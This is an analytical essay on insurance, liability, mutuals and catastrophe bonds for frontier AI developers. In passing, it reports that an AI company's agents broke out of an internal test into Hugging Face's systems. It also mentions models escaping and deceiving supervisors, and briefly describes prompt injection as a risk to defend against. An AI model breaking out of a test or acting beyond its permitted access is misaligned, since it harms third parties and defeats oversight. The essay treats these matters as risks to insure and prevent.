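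Trout concludes that insurers can improve on liability only where something has already weakened developers' incentives. In this example, incentives are weaker because each developer ignores the benefit of its research to the other four. If developers were rational and well informed, could pay for all the harm they did and had no other weakened incentives, liability alone would lead them to take the right amount of care, and insurance could only reduce that care.

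### The insurer's tools

American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and adjusts each premium according to the results. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, suggests that an AI insurer could base its premiums on the computing power used to train a model, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer deploys it. The insurer would charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, so a developer could lower its premium by letting outsiders examine its systems.

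Monitoring can change behaviour. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer track their driving in the hope of a discount. They were already safer than average and became 30% safer. But these drivers had volunteered, and a developer that has to buy insurance may be much less cooperative.

Insurers can also refuse to sell a policy unless the customer takes certain precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often require multi-factor authentication, which makes a stolen password less useful. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to hijack the AI system that reads it. If the policyholder breaks the conditions, the insurer may refuse to pay. This gives policyholders a strong incentive to comply, but a refusal after a catastrophe could leave the victims without compensation.

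Exclusions have a similar drawback when a developer could never afford the excluded loss. The exclusion then protects the insurer but gives the developer no new reason to be careful. A developer that can afford the loss still has a reason to prevent it, because it would pay the full amount itself.

Some insurers have gone further and paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal government did, and later lobbied to make airbags compulsory. They did this because safer cars meant fewer claims on policies they had already sold.

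Insurers often combine their conditions into a standard that many policyholders can follow. In 1894 fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment, which was then new and burned down a lot of buildings. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark now appears on billions of products. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, wants AI insurers to require a safety and security standard before they issue a policy. His employer, AIUC, offers a standard for AI agents as well as insurance, so it would benefit if the practice spread. (He finished the underlying research before he joined, and AIUC did not fund it.)

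A standard helps only if the people who write it know which precautions work. The fire insurers could test a cable to see whether it overheated. An AI standard can require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities and restrict access to its model weights, but nobody can yet say how much these steps reduce the chance of a catastrophe. An insurer could still reasonably require them, but it would struggle to decide how much to lower the premium in return.

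Evidence from other industries suggests that insurance works better against large accidents than against frequent, minor ones. According to studies that Trout reviews, environmental insurance seems to reduce severe pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from underground storage tanks, but it seems to reduce frequent, minor pollution only slightly or even make it worse. He thinks the same pattern would hold for AI.

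### What insurers might correct in frontier AI

A chatbot that invents fewer facts will sell better, so its developer has a reason to improve it whether or not anyone can sue. Customers have much less reason to pay for precautions that would stop an unreleased model from escaping and attacking a stranger's computers. Trout therefore expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that harm outsiders.

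He blames competition for much of the neglect. A developer that spends six months on containment may lose its lead to one that does not, and its managers may fear falling behind more than a lawsuit that will probably never come. In a survey he cites, 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This fits his account, though it does not prove that companies spend too little, because researchers may favour their own field. If every developer had to satisfy the same insurer, none would fall behind the others by taking the precautions it required.

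Developers also share a reputation. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 damaged the whole American nuclear industry, not just the plant's owner. A similar AI accident could turn the public against every developer, and a company that skimps on safety bears only part of that damage.

Even well-intentioned developers could cause a catastrophe, because one developer's mistake may be enough. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous kind of model was safe, the chance that at least one released it would be 41%. If they all needed approval from one insurer that independently made the same mistake 10% of the time, the chance would fall to about 4%. It would fall much less if the insurer relied on the developers' own tests, because the insurer would then tend to repeat their mistakes.

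Trout adds that young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect unlikely disasters, and that developers may expect the government to rescue them if a disaster is large enough. Insurers, by contrast, dislike uncertain risks and must legally hold capital for bad years.

Most of these benefits depend on one insurer covering most of the industry. If several insurers compete, one that pays for safety research has to share the results with its policyholders, and a rival can then offer them a lower price. Trout accepts this and argues for a single specialised insurer. That insurer would have great power over a handful of companies, and a developer that thought its demands were foolish could not switch to another.

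### The evidence from cyber insurance

Insurers have already tried to manage one fast-changing digital risk, cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that more than two decades of cyber insurance did little to reduce policyholders' exposure to attack, and they expect AI insurance to do worse.

Cyber insurers began with poor data. American states required companies to report thefts of personal data, but companies could usually keep ransomware and espionage secret, and did so to protect their reputations. Attackers also kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020 insurers received far more ransomware claims than they had expected, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

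Insurers judged each customer's security mainly with long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had set it up badly. Insurers could have inspected companies more thoroughly, but they worried that customers and brokers would find this intrusive and go elsewhere. They also based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often got no discount.

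The insurers also did not know which precautions to demand. They required common ones such as firewalls and encryption but often had little evidence of which worked best. Their records of claims from thousands of attacks often left out which safeguards a company had in place when attackers got in, which made it hard to learn which defences had failed.

Lawyers were partly responsible. After an attack, the insurer typically supplied a lawyer to oversee the investigation, and the lawyer sometimes did not want the findings recorded or shared in case they helped someone sue. Suppose investigators find that hackers entered a hospital through a server whose security warnings staff had ignored for months. If the lawyer keeps that out of the written report, the insurer cannot learn to ask other hospitals about ignored warnings. Trout says that lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing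 their findings even with the company that was attacked. This secrecy reduces the claims the insurer faces but makes the next attack more likely.

Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could manage some AI risks well, such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are visible and common enough for insurers to count. They are much more pessimistic about AI agents and chatbots, because companies can hide many of the failures and a victim may never learn that an attacker used AI. There may be no useful record for biological attacks.

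### How well the replies hold up

Trout replies that cyber insurers have learned from their mistakes. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they have agreed to require certain controls, including software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. This is fair evidence that insurers can learn, but he gives no figures showing that the changes reduced harm, and the learning took about two decades. Scans also suit cyber risk better than AI risk, because an outside scan can find a server with a known flaw but cannot show whether a developer's next model would deceive its supervisors.

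AI insurers do have the advantage that they can cheaply attack a live system to see how it fails, which nobody would do to a nuclear reactor. But to assess catastrophic risk, they would also need access to unreleased models and information about how the developer uses them internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an insurer that examined only OpenAI's products would have missed the danger.

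Cyber insurance has been profitable, which Trout takes as evidence that insurers can price a new risk well enough overall. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers spent only 32.4% of their premiums on claims. But profits are very weak evidence of whether insurers prevented harm. For example, if claims rise from $50 million to $100 million while premiums rise from $100 million to $250 million, the share spent on claims falls from 50% to 40%, even though the harm has doubled.

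His best reply is that even crude prices can discourage risky activity. If premiums rise with a company's revenue or computing power, a developer that deploys twice as many agents pays roughly twice as much. The insurer needs only figures it can check and doesn't have to assess the developer's safety work. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence does not refute this, because cyber premiums did depend on revenue.

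The effect could be very small, though. A $2 billion policy priced at 8% of its limit would cost $160 million a year, which is less than Anthropic earned on an average day in the three months to September 2026. Anthropic would not train fewer models because of a bill that size, but it would be a heavy burden for a developer with revenue of $500 million. For the richest developers, the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions, which worked badly in cyber insurance.

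Trout also argues that insurers price catastrophe risk fairly well when they know they are covering it. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time estimated once in every 20,000 years. This was a striking success for the insurers, but they could assume that next year's reactors would be much like this year's, whereas frontier models change far more quickly.

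Trout concedes that a liability insurer can cut its costs either by preventing accidents or by making them harder to sue over, and he thinks only new laws can push insurers towards prevention. He wants laws that require companies to disclose incidents and that clarify liability. Schwarcz and Wolff agree about disclosure but think liability is the wrong focus. They point out that Congress did not pass a general law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, and they blame the delay on officials who assumed insurers would collect the data. This history supports requiring developers to report incidents now, whether or not they have to buy insurance.

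### Two ways to write a mandate

Developers have little reason to insure against losses they could never pay, so Trout thinks the law would have to require insurance. He compares a mandate he expects to achieve almost nothing with one he thinks could work.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
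| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes named in the law |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Barred for risks such as infrastructure failure and biological weapons |
| Pure captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Strength of the insurer | No minimum rating | A high rating, such as an A from the agency AM Best |

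Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers to compete for the new customers. They would sell small policies that exclude catastrophes, and wait to learn from claims what to charge. This is a sensible way to learn about chatbot errors, but it would do nothing about a disaster that had not happened yet. Insurers would also spread their attention over thousands of policyholders.

The largest developers would probably use pure captives, as Google and Microsoft already do for some risks. When a pure captive pays a claim, its parent's shareholders lose the money, so the captive gives them no added protection. It could still help victims if it has to keep reserves. But the arrangement brings in no outside judgement, and the captive has no reason to research risks for the rest of the industry. Trout also worries that if the biggest customers insured themselves, smaller developers would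 have trouble finding coverage.

The narrow mandate would give an insurer more reason to investigate. Insurers told Trout that policies above about $100 million already get much more attention than smaller ones. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a few developers would have to work out how a catastrophe might happen and what would prevent it before the first big claim. The rating requirement would keep out weak insurers that would sell cheap policies and then go bankrupt when they had to pay.

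But insurers may be unwilling to sell the policy. Trout estimates from his conversations with insurers that a few would cover these catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit. A developer would pay $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million of cover, while the same amount of ordinary cyber cover usually costs between $150,000 and $1.5 million. He expects the market to fail altogether much above $500 million. These figures are informal and may be out of date, but his own mandate starts at four times the level at which he expects insurers to stop selling.

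On its own, the narrow mandate could forbid frontier development by requiring a policy that does not exist. To avoid this, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual and, if they refused, make insurance companies cover them through a joint pool.

Weil is less troubled by the cost. If a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium, he says, "that is the system working". He is right if the premium is high because the developer is dangerous. But an insurer may also refuse to sell coverage because it has too little capital or dislikes uncertainty, and a careful developer would then have to stop along with a reckless one.

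The deductible matters as much as the coverage limit. The richest developers could pay for a $2 billion accident themselves. If a mandate moved nearly all of that loss to an insurer, it would create moral hazard, and the insurer's inspections would have to be good enough to offset it. This is less of a concern for smaller developers, which could not pay for such an accident anyway.

Trout notes that Weil would prefer cover that begins only after the developer has spent all its assets. This would keep the developer's money at stake, but an insurer has little reason to inspect a trillion-dollar company if it expects to pay only after that company has gone bankrupt. A deductible of a few hundred million dollars might be a reasonable compromise for the largest developers. It would be large enough to matter to their managers, and the insurer would still lose money in accidents likely enough to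 worry about.

### Insurers or independent verifiers?

Other scholars would have expert auditors check AI developers without insuring them. Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets". As Weil describes the idea, the government would set the level of safety it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it, and developers would have to pay one of these regulators for oversight. Dean Ball supports a similar scheme. Its supporters call the private bodies independent verification organisations and argue that they would understand the technology better than a government agency and could update their rules faster.

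Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifier. A strict verifier might lose customers to a lenient one, as happened with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for a good rating. An insurer that approves a dangerous developer, however, has to pay for the accidents. Weil thinks this would lead insurers to compete on accuracy rather than leniency, and that they could hire the same experts a verifier would.

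He also explains why Underwriters Laboratories remains trustworthy even though manufacturers now pay for its tests. In his account, the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want a reliable safety mark. But many of the people a frontier model might harm are not customers of anyone involved.

Supporters of verifiers answer that the government could revoke the licence of any that passed developers too easily. Weil thinks that spotting bad audits would take the same expertise the government lacks, which was the reason for using private verifiers. This is slightly overstated, because an agency could have a second verifier repeat some randomly chosen audits and investigate any disagreements. It could also assign verifiers to developers and set the verifiers' fees, which would remove most of the incentive to be lenient.

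California has adopted a mild version of the verifiers' approach. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, although Weil had written in July that SB 813 had failed. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent verification organisations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before carrying out audits needed to comply with state AI law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

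Neither law requires developers to get an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability, though this sounds weaker than the defence SB 813 originally offered. Auditors must not check their own earlier work or have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

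These rules would stop a developer from hiring a firm that it partly owns. They probably would not stop an auditor from being lenient to get next year's contract, since almost any auditor paid by its client hopes to be rehired. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, defended the laws by saying that industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but the laws still let a developer choose its auditor.

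Other governments are trying stronger versions. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal officials. Connecticut has set up a pilot programme with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought some of California's deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies, where they could learn much more than they would from reading documents once a year.

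Weil's comparison is too favorable to insurers in one respect. Cyber insurers had their own money at risk and still relied on questionnaires, because they feared that stricter inspections would drive customers away. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is not enough and that an insurer also needs adequate capital and policyholders who share the losses.

Insurers also lose their advantage as regulators for the largest disasters. Suppose an insurer sells a developer $2 billion of cover and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a $2 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm to society is $200 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $200,000 of it. Weil says that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and have public officials keep monitoring the risks that insurance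 does not cover.

The two approaches could work together. An insurer could choose and pay a registered auditor to inspect a developer, so the auditor's client would lose money if the report were wrong. A publicly appointed verifier could focus on catastrophes too large or strange for any premium to reflect. Weil suggests adding insurance to the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight.

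### Why a mandate does little without liability

A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes. Suppose a developer has to buy $2 billion of coverage and has a 1% chance each year of causing at least that much harm. If the victims would certainly win in court, the insurer expects to pay $20 million a year and would spend up to $10 million on a measure that halved the risk. If the victims had a one-in-five chance of winning, the insurer would spend no more than $2 million. If Congress protected developers from liability for misuse by criminals, the insurer would spend nothing to prevent that misuse, no matter how large a policy the law required.

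Fines are not a good substitute. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. Victims would still have to sue, usually for negligence.

Negligence liability could give an insurer that covered every frontier developer a further reason not to look for better precautions. Courts often judge a company by what the rest of its industry does, so once some developers used a better precaution, courts could start to blame the others for failing to. Trout therefore expects such an insurer to bring careless developers up to the usual standard but to be less interested in raising it. This is a problem for his proposal, because he wants a single insurer partly so that it will pay for research. Strict liability would solve the problem, because a better precaution could then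 only save the insurer money.

Strict liability would also give lawyers less to argue about. An insurer could no longer save money by hiding evidence of carelessness, although it might still hide evidence that the developer's system caused the harm. The insurer would also have a reason to lobby against any law that widened developers' liability. Trout cites a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of the insurance lobby's influence, but an insurer with only a few very rich policyholders might lobby harder.

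Trout cites workers' compensation as a success. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working conditions also changed greatly over those years, so the whole decline cannot be attributed to insurers. But insurers could count injuries every year and see whether their advice was working, which an insurer of AI catastrophes could not do.

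A legislature could pay victims from a public fund so that they wouldn't need to sue, but how it raised the money would determine whether developers became more careful. The American fund for oil spills is financed mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout expects this sort of fund to create the worst moral hazard, and thinks it makes sense only alongside strict regulation.

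## Sharing catastrophic losses across the industry and investors

Trout's proposed mandate would require a $2 billion catastrophe policy that he doubts commercial insurers would sell. Developers would have to get that coverage elsewhere, most obviously from one another or from bond investors. American nuclear companies already have to help pay for one another's accidents, and most proposals for AI start from that arrangement.

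### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, electricity companies refused to build nuclear reactors while a single accident could ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the companies' liability and guaranteed some money for victims. Insurers covered the first $60 million of an accident, and the federal government promised another $500 million. A 1975 amendment began to replace the government's money with charges on reactor owners. The federal promise effectively ended for large reactors in November 1982, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

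Reactor owners now bear all the liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. In return, their liability is capped at the combined total of the layers in this table.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, under the site's own policy | $500 million |
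| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares per reactor | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes for more | Not fixed |

These figures come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last updated in 2025. Trout and colleagues give an outdated figure of about $13 billion for the second layer.

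Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage. The site's policy pays the first $500 million, which leaves $4.5 billion, or about $47 million for each of the 95 reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. This limit protects the owners, but victims would have to wait two years for all the money to be collected, or more than six if the accident used up the whole second layer.

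Owners pay nothing for the second layer until an accident happens, so the money will be there only if they can still pay then. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, an older report by Congress's auditors, examined the insurance rules for plants owned by limited liability companies, which may own little else.

For large reactors, Congress has committed itself to consider further relief after a disaster, but the Act does not say where the money would come from. Trout and colleagues and CSIS both overstate this commitment when they describe the government as backing the two private layers.

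### What the claims record can prove

The worst American reactor accident happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when insurers had $140 million available. They began advancing living expenses to evacuated families almost immediately, and later asked for unspent money back and received several thousand dollars. They also paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the accident had cost the insurers about $71 million, including $29 million in expenses.

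According to Arceneaux and colleagues, people made claims over 243 alleged nuclear incidents between 1957 and 2018, and insurers paid about $522 million in total. No accident has reached the second layer. The record is good evidence that insurers pay first-layer claims quickly, but we can't tell from it whether reactor owners would pay billions of dollars for a competitor's accident.

The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Because three reactors released radiation, the American liability limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, about half that amount.

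The second layer also does little to deter accidents. In the $5 billion example, a company with one reactor pays about $47 million towards the second layer whether the accident happened at its own plant or at another company's. It has other reasons to be careful, because an accident could destroy a valuable plant and the NRC could take away its licence. A reckless AI developer without equally strong reasons to be careful would gain a lot from splitting its losses evenly with its rivals.

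### How similar are reactors and AI models?

Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they studied. Both could do enormous harm, and an AI system with access to critical infrastructure might do it before anyone could intervene. They acknowledge that some critics reject comparisons with nuclear weapons, which are centrally controlled and have clear physical limits, but reply that they are comparing AI with civilian power stations.

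This only partly answers the critics. A power station also has physical limits, because it stays in one place and the amount of fuel it holds restricts how much radiation it can release, whereas a thief can copy an AI model and run it anywhere.

Insurers also understand reactors much better than AI. American Nuclear Insurers charges an average of about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover at a single-reactor site, or 0.22% of the limit. The insurers Trout spoke to wanted 6–10% to cover AI catastrophes, about 27 to 45 times as much per dollar of cover.

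Each participant also owes more when fewer share the loss. Raising $15 billion from the owners of 95 reactors would require $158 million per reactor, but raising it from five frontier developers would require $3 billion from each. Anthropic could pay that out of cash, but a smaller developer might go bankrupt.

### A mutual of frontier developers

Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, far more than the claims from the public. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and decontaminating each site, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells it to reactor owners. NEIL is a mutual, so the companies it insures also own it. Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers could set up a similar mutual to insure one another against catastrophes. (Trout's employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance.)

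One argument for mutual insurers is that they have the best record of combining lasting financial protection with effective private oversight, partly because each member has a reason to object when another takes risks with the group's money and reputation.

Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of a $10 billion accident, and they share every loss equally through a mutual insurer. One of them could halve its own risk by spending $20 million a year. If it were uninsured and able to pay for the accident, it would save $50 million a year in expected losses, so it would spend the money. As a member of the mutual, it would save only $10 million, so it wouldn't. But the other four would save $40 million between them, so they have good reason to make the precaution a condition of membership.

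To enforce that condition, the mutual's inspectors would have to see unreleased models and internal safety tests, which a developer wants to hide from its competitors. Electricity companies often serve different regions and lose few customers by admitting a fault to one another, whereas frontier developers compete for the same customers. The mutual could employ its own inspectors, or borrow engineers from members under strict confidentiality, and tell the other members only whether a developer had passed.

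NEIL's members also have more to lose from hiding a fault than members of an AI mutual would. NEIL insures its members' own plants, so a member that deceives inspectors risks wrecking its own reactor. An AI mutual would mainly cover harm to third parties, so it would need large deductibles and the power to raise a careless member's premium.

The mutual also needs rules for admitting members. If only the three biggest developers belonged, a smaller rival could cause a catastrophe without any cover, but admitting everyone would make the biggest developers insure companies they knew little about. If the law required developers to have catastrophe cover and only the mutual sold it, a developer the mutual rejected could not operate. A regulator should therefore approve the admission rules and hear appeals.

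Five members are too few to build up a large reserve quickly. In the example, their expected losses total $500 million a year. If the mutual charged that much in premiums and had no accidents, it would take 20 years to save enough to cover one. Until then, it would need reinsurance or the right to demand more money from members after an accident.

That demand would come at a bad time. Frontier developers train similar models in similar ways, so a technique that strips the safeguards from one model may work on several others. If accidents caused by such a technique bankrupted two of the five members, the other three would have to pay for both. Even a single accident might frighten investors into selling shares in every AI company, leaving the other members poorer just when the mutual needed their money.

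#### The risk of collusion

A mutual would also give a few powerful competitors a reason to meet regularly and agree on rules. They might use safety as an excuse to keep out newcomers or delay products that would lower prices.

The mutual's members could also agree to do too little about safety. Because courts judge negligence partly by industry practice, each member could defend a weak standard by pointing out that the others had adopted it. Trout and colleagues expect the mutual to be independent enough to check any single member, but that would not help if all the members wanted the same weak standard.

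Competition law already restricts such agreements, but it could also discourage useful ones, like a joint decision to delay a dangerous kind of model. Congress could exempt specific safety agreements while leaving prices, customers and ordinary product releases under the usual rules. A public official could attend the meetings to check that members stay within the exemption.

### Making rivals pay the remainder

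Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a developer cannot pay all the damages it owes for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest, whether or not they have formed a mutual. He took the idea from state guaranty associations, which require insurers to cover the unpaid claims of an insurer that becomes insolvent.

Each developer's share would depend on how much risk it posed, which Friedman suggests estimating from its computing power, the size of its models (in parameters) and its AI revenue. As a simplified example, suppose Developer A causes $60 billion of damage and can pay only $20 billion, so its four rivals divide the other $40 billion. Each rival's share could be the average of its percentage of the four companies' total computing power and its percentage of their total AI revenue.

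| Developer | Computing power | AI revenue | Share of the remainder | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | 50% | 45% | $18 billion |
| C | 30% | 30% | 30% | $12 billion |
| D | 20% | 15% | 17.5% | $7 billion |
| E | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | $3 billion |

Suppose A has a 1% chance each year of causing this accident, and a precaution costing $250 million a year would halve it. The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by $300 million a year. A would save only $100 million of that, because it can never lose more than $20 billion, so it would not take the precaution on its own. Under Friedman's scheme, its rivals would save the other $200 million. They could offer A $160 million a year towards the cost, and all five companies would be better off.

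The rivals might still fail to agree, because E would save only $15 million a year and would be happy to let B and C pay. The rivals would also have to know that the precaution existed and be able to check that A was using it. Friedman expects developers to negotiate safety agreements, share tools for controlling their models and accept outside audits, but sharing the liability does not by itself give B the right to inspect A's laboratory. Friedman thinks developers might form mutuals to handle these costs, as many large American law firms have done even though they compete and could buy commercial insurance. A mutual with the power to inspect its members would address the problem better than informal pressure.

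#### Careful companies and reckless ones

B could take every reasonable precaution and still owe $18 billion because A was reckless. Friedman defends this on the grounds that somebody has to bear the loss A can't pay. Under present law the victims bear it, and they can do much less than B to make A act carefully. If B fears that the scheme will make A more reckless, it has more reason to watch A closely.

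This is a good reason to charge the industry rather than leave victims unpaid, but it does not solve B's incentive problem. Computing power and revenue measure how big a developer is, not how careful it is. If B doubled its safety budget, it would still owe $18 billion. A cautious company might respond by quitting frontier AI, leaving less cautious companies with fewer rivals to help pay for their accidents. The formula should therefore include the results of independent safety inspections, even though inspectors will sometimes be wrong. Parameter count is a particularly poor measure, since Friedman himself warns that new designs may become dangerous at smaller sizes.

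The scheme need not weaken A's incentive to be careful. If its rivals pay only after A has lost everything, A loses the same $20 billion it would under ordinary liability. Friedman calls this condition an exhaustion threshold and considers it the cleanest way to limit moral hazard.

He nonetheless worries that bankrupting A could be a mistake if A were close to an important safety advance, or if a less scrupulous company might buy its technology and hire its staff. He suggests that the other developers could sometimes pay earlier and treat their payments as loans. If they took over once A had paid $10 billion, and A did not expect to repay the rest, halving the risk would save A $50 million a year instead of $100 million. Every developer in trouble would also claim to be close to an important advance. If A's safety team is worth saving, a bankruptcy court could keep the business running while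 wiping out its shareholders.

The rivals may also be unable to pay. If E were worth only $2 billion, its $3 billion bill would bankrupt it and leave another $1 billion unpaid. The law would have to specify whether B, C and D owed that as well. Annual limits like those for reactor owners would make a chain of bankruptcies less likely, but victims would again have to wait for their money.

Like compulsory insurance, Friedman's scheme does little unless courts hold the original developer liable, as he acknowledges.

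### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors outside the AI industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes adapting these bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes, to AI.

The developer would set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to issue the bonds and hold the money. Suppose investors buy $500 million of bonds and the vehicle puts the money in safe assets. The investors earn the interest on those assets, and the developer pays them another 8% a year, or $40 million. If the bonds mature without a disaster, the investors get their $500 million back. If an event defined in the contract occurs, the vehicle releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage.

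The $500 million is already in the vehicle before a disaster happens, so it remains available even if the developer and its rivals have all gone bankrupt. The contract should require the money to be paid directly to victims, because otherwise the developer's other creditors might claim it.

#### What the price implies

Investors demand an extra payment larger than their expected loss because they dislike large, uncertain risks. If the extra payment is 8% a year and investors want four times their expected loss, their expected loss is 2% of their investment a year. If they would lose their whole investment in a disaster, this implies a 2% yearly chance of the disaster. For a total loss like this, the implied chance is *s/m*, where *s* is the extra payment and *m* is the multiple investors demand.

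| Multiple investors demand | Implied yearly chance at 8% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 5 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 1% |

Nobody can directly observe the multiple of expected loss that investors are paid. According to AI Frontiers, it has usually been between two and five for existing catastrophe bonds, and higher for new or poorly understood risks. The AI Frontiers proposal for AI risks assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a payment of 10–14%, or five to seven times the expected loss. Someone who saw the 14% payment and assumed a multiple of four would put the expected loss at 3.5% a year instead of 2%.

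Prices might be more useful for comparing developers. If two developers issued bonds with identical terms, and one had to pay 6% while the other had to pay 12%, investors would probably think the second was about twice as likely to cause the disaster. But the price would carry little information about how bad a disaster might be, because investors in a $500 million bond lose $500 million whether the damage is $10 billion or $10 trillion.

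Investors would also face adverse selection, because a developer that had seen alarming internal test results would be especially eager to sell them the risk. Trout and colleagues therefore doubt that the bond market could price the risk correctly on its own, and think somebody would still have to inspect the developers. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy because they did not understand the contract.

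Investors would also charge more because an AI disaster would probably hurt their other investments. A hurricane in Florida has little effect on most shares, but an AI catastrophe could cause technology shares to crash. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. The cost of that protection would make the bond's price even harder to interpret.

#### Defining the disaster

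The contract has to state exactly what makes investors lose their money. This could be a court's award of damages, which would be accurate but might take years. It could instead be an event that outsiders can measure, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources without permission. Victims would then get paid faster, but the event might happen without much harm, or serious harm might happen without the event.

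The Hugging Face incident shows why it is hard to choose what triggers a bond's payout. If the trigger had been an AI system breaking out of a test and entering another company's servers, investors could have lost everything over a breach that seems to have done fairly modest damage. A bond that paid only after a large court award would have paid nothing.

A third option is to pay when total AI losses across the industry pass a set amount. Nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, but a careful developer's bond would depend partly on its rivals' accidents. AI Frontiers suggests combining methods, so that a measurable event could move the money into a protected account and a court could decide later whether to release it.

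Vague wording could delay payment for years. CSIS gives the example of the drug company Merck, which spent years in court with its insurers over whether the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack counted as an act of war. They settled the dispute, worth about $1.4 billion, in January 2024.

#### How much the bonds could pay

In the proposal's example, five developers each spend about $10 million a year. At an annual price of 10–14% of the cover, that would buy roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if governments required catastrophe bonds and investors gained confidence in them. Covering $20 billion at the same prices would cost $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year. The bonds are expensive because investors have to put up the full amount in advance, whereas an insurer can use the same capital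 to back many policies. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

The bonds proposed in AI Frontiers are also meant to make developers safer. Independent evaluators would score each developer's safety practices on a Catastrophic Risk Index, and developers with worse scores would pay investors more. At the proposed size, the financial incentive would be tiny. If a bad score raised the payment by two percentage points on a $100 million bond, the developer would pay an extra $2 million a year. A company with billions in revenue would hardly notice that cost, though it might care about the embarrassment of a bad score.

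### Combining the layers

Several authors would use more than one of these sources of money. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, a shared industry pool and federal reinsurance. In the paper's 2025 preprint, the pool covers recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government covers rare disasters.

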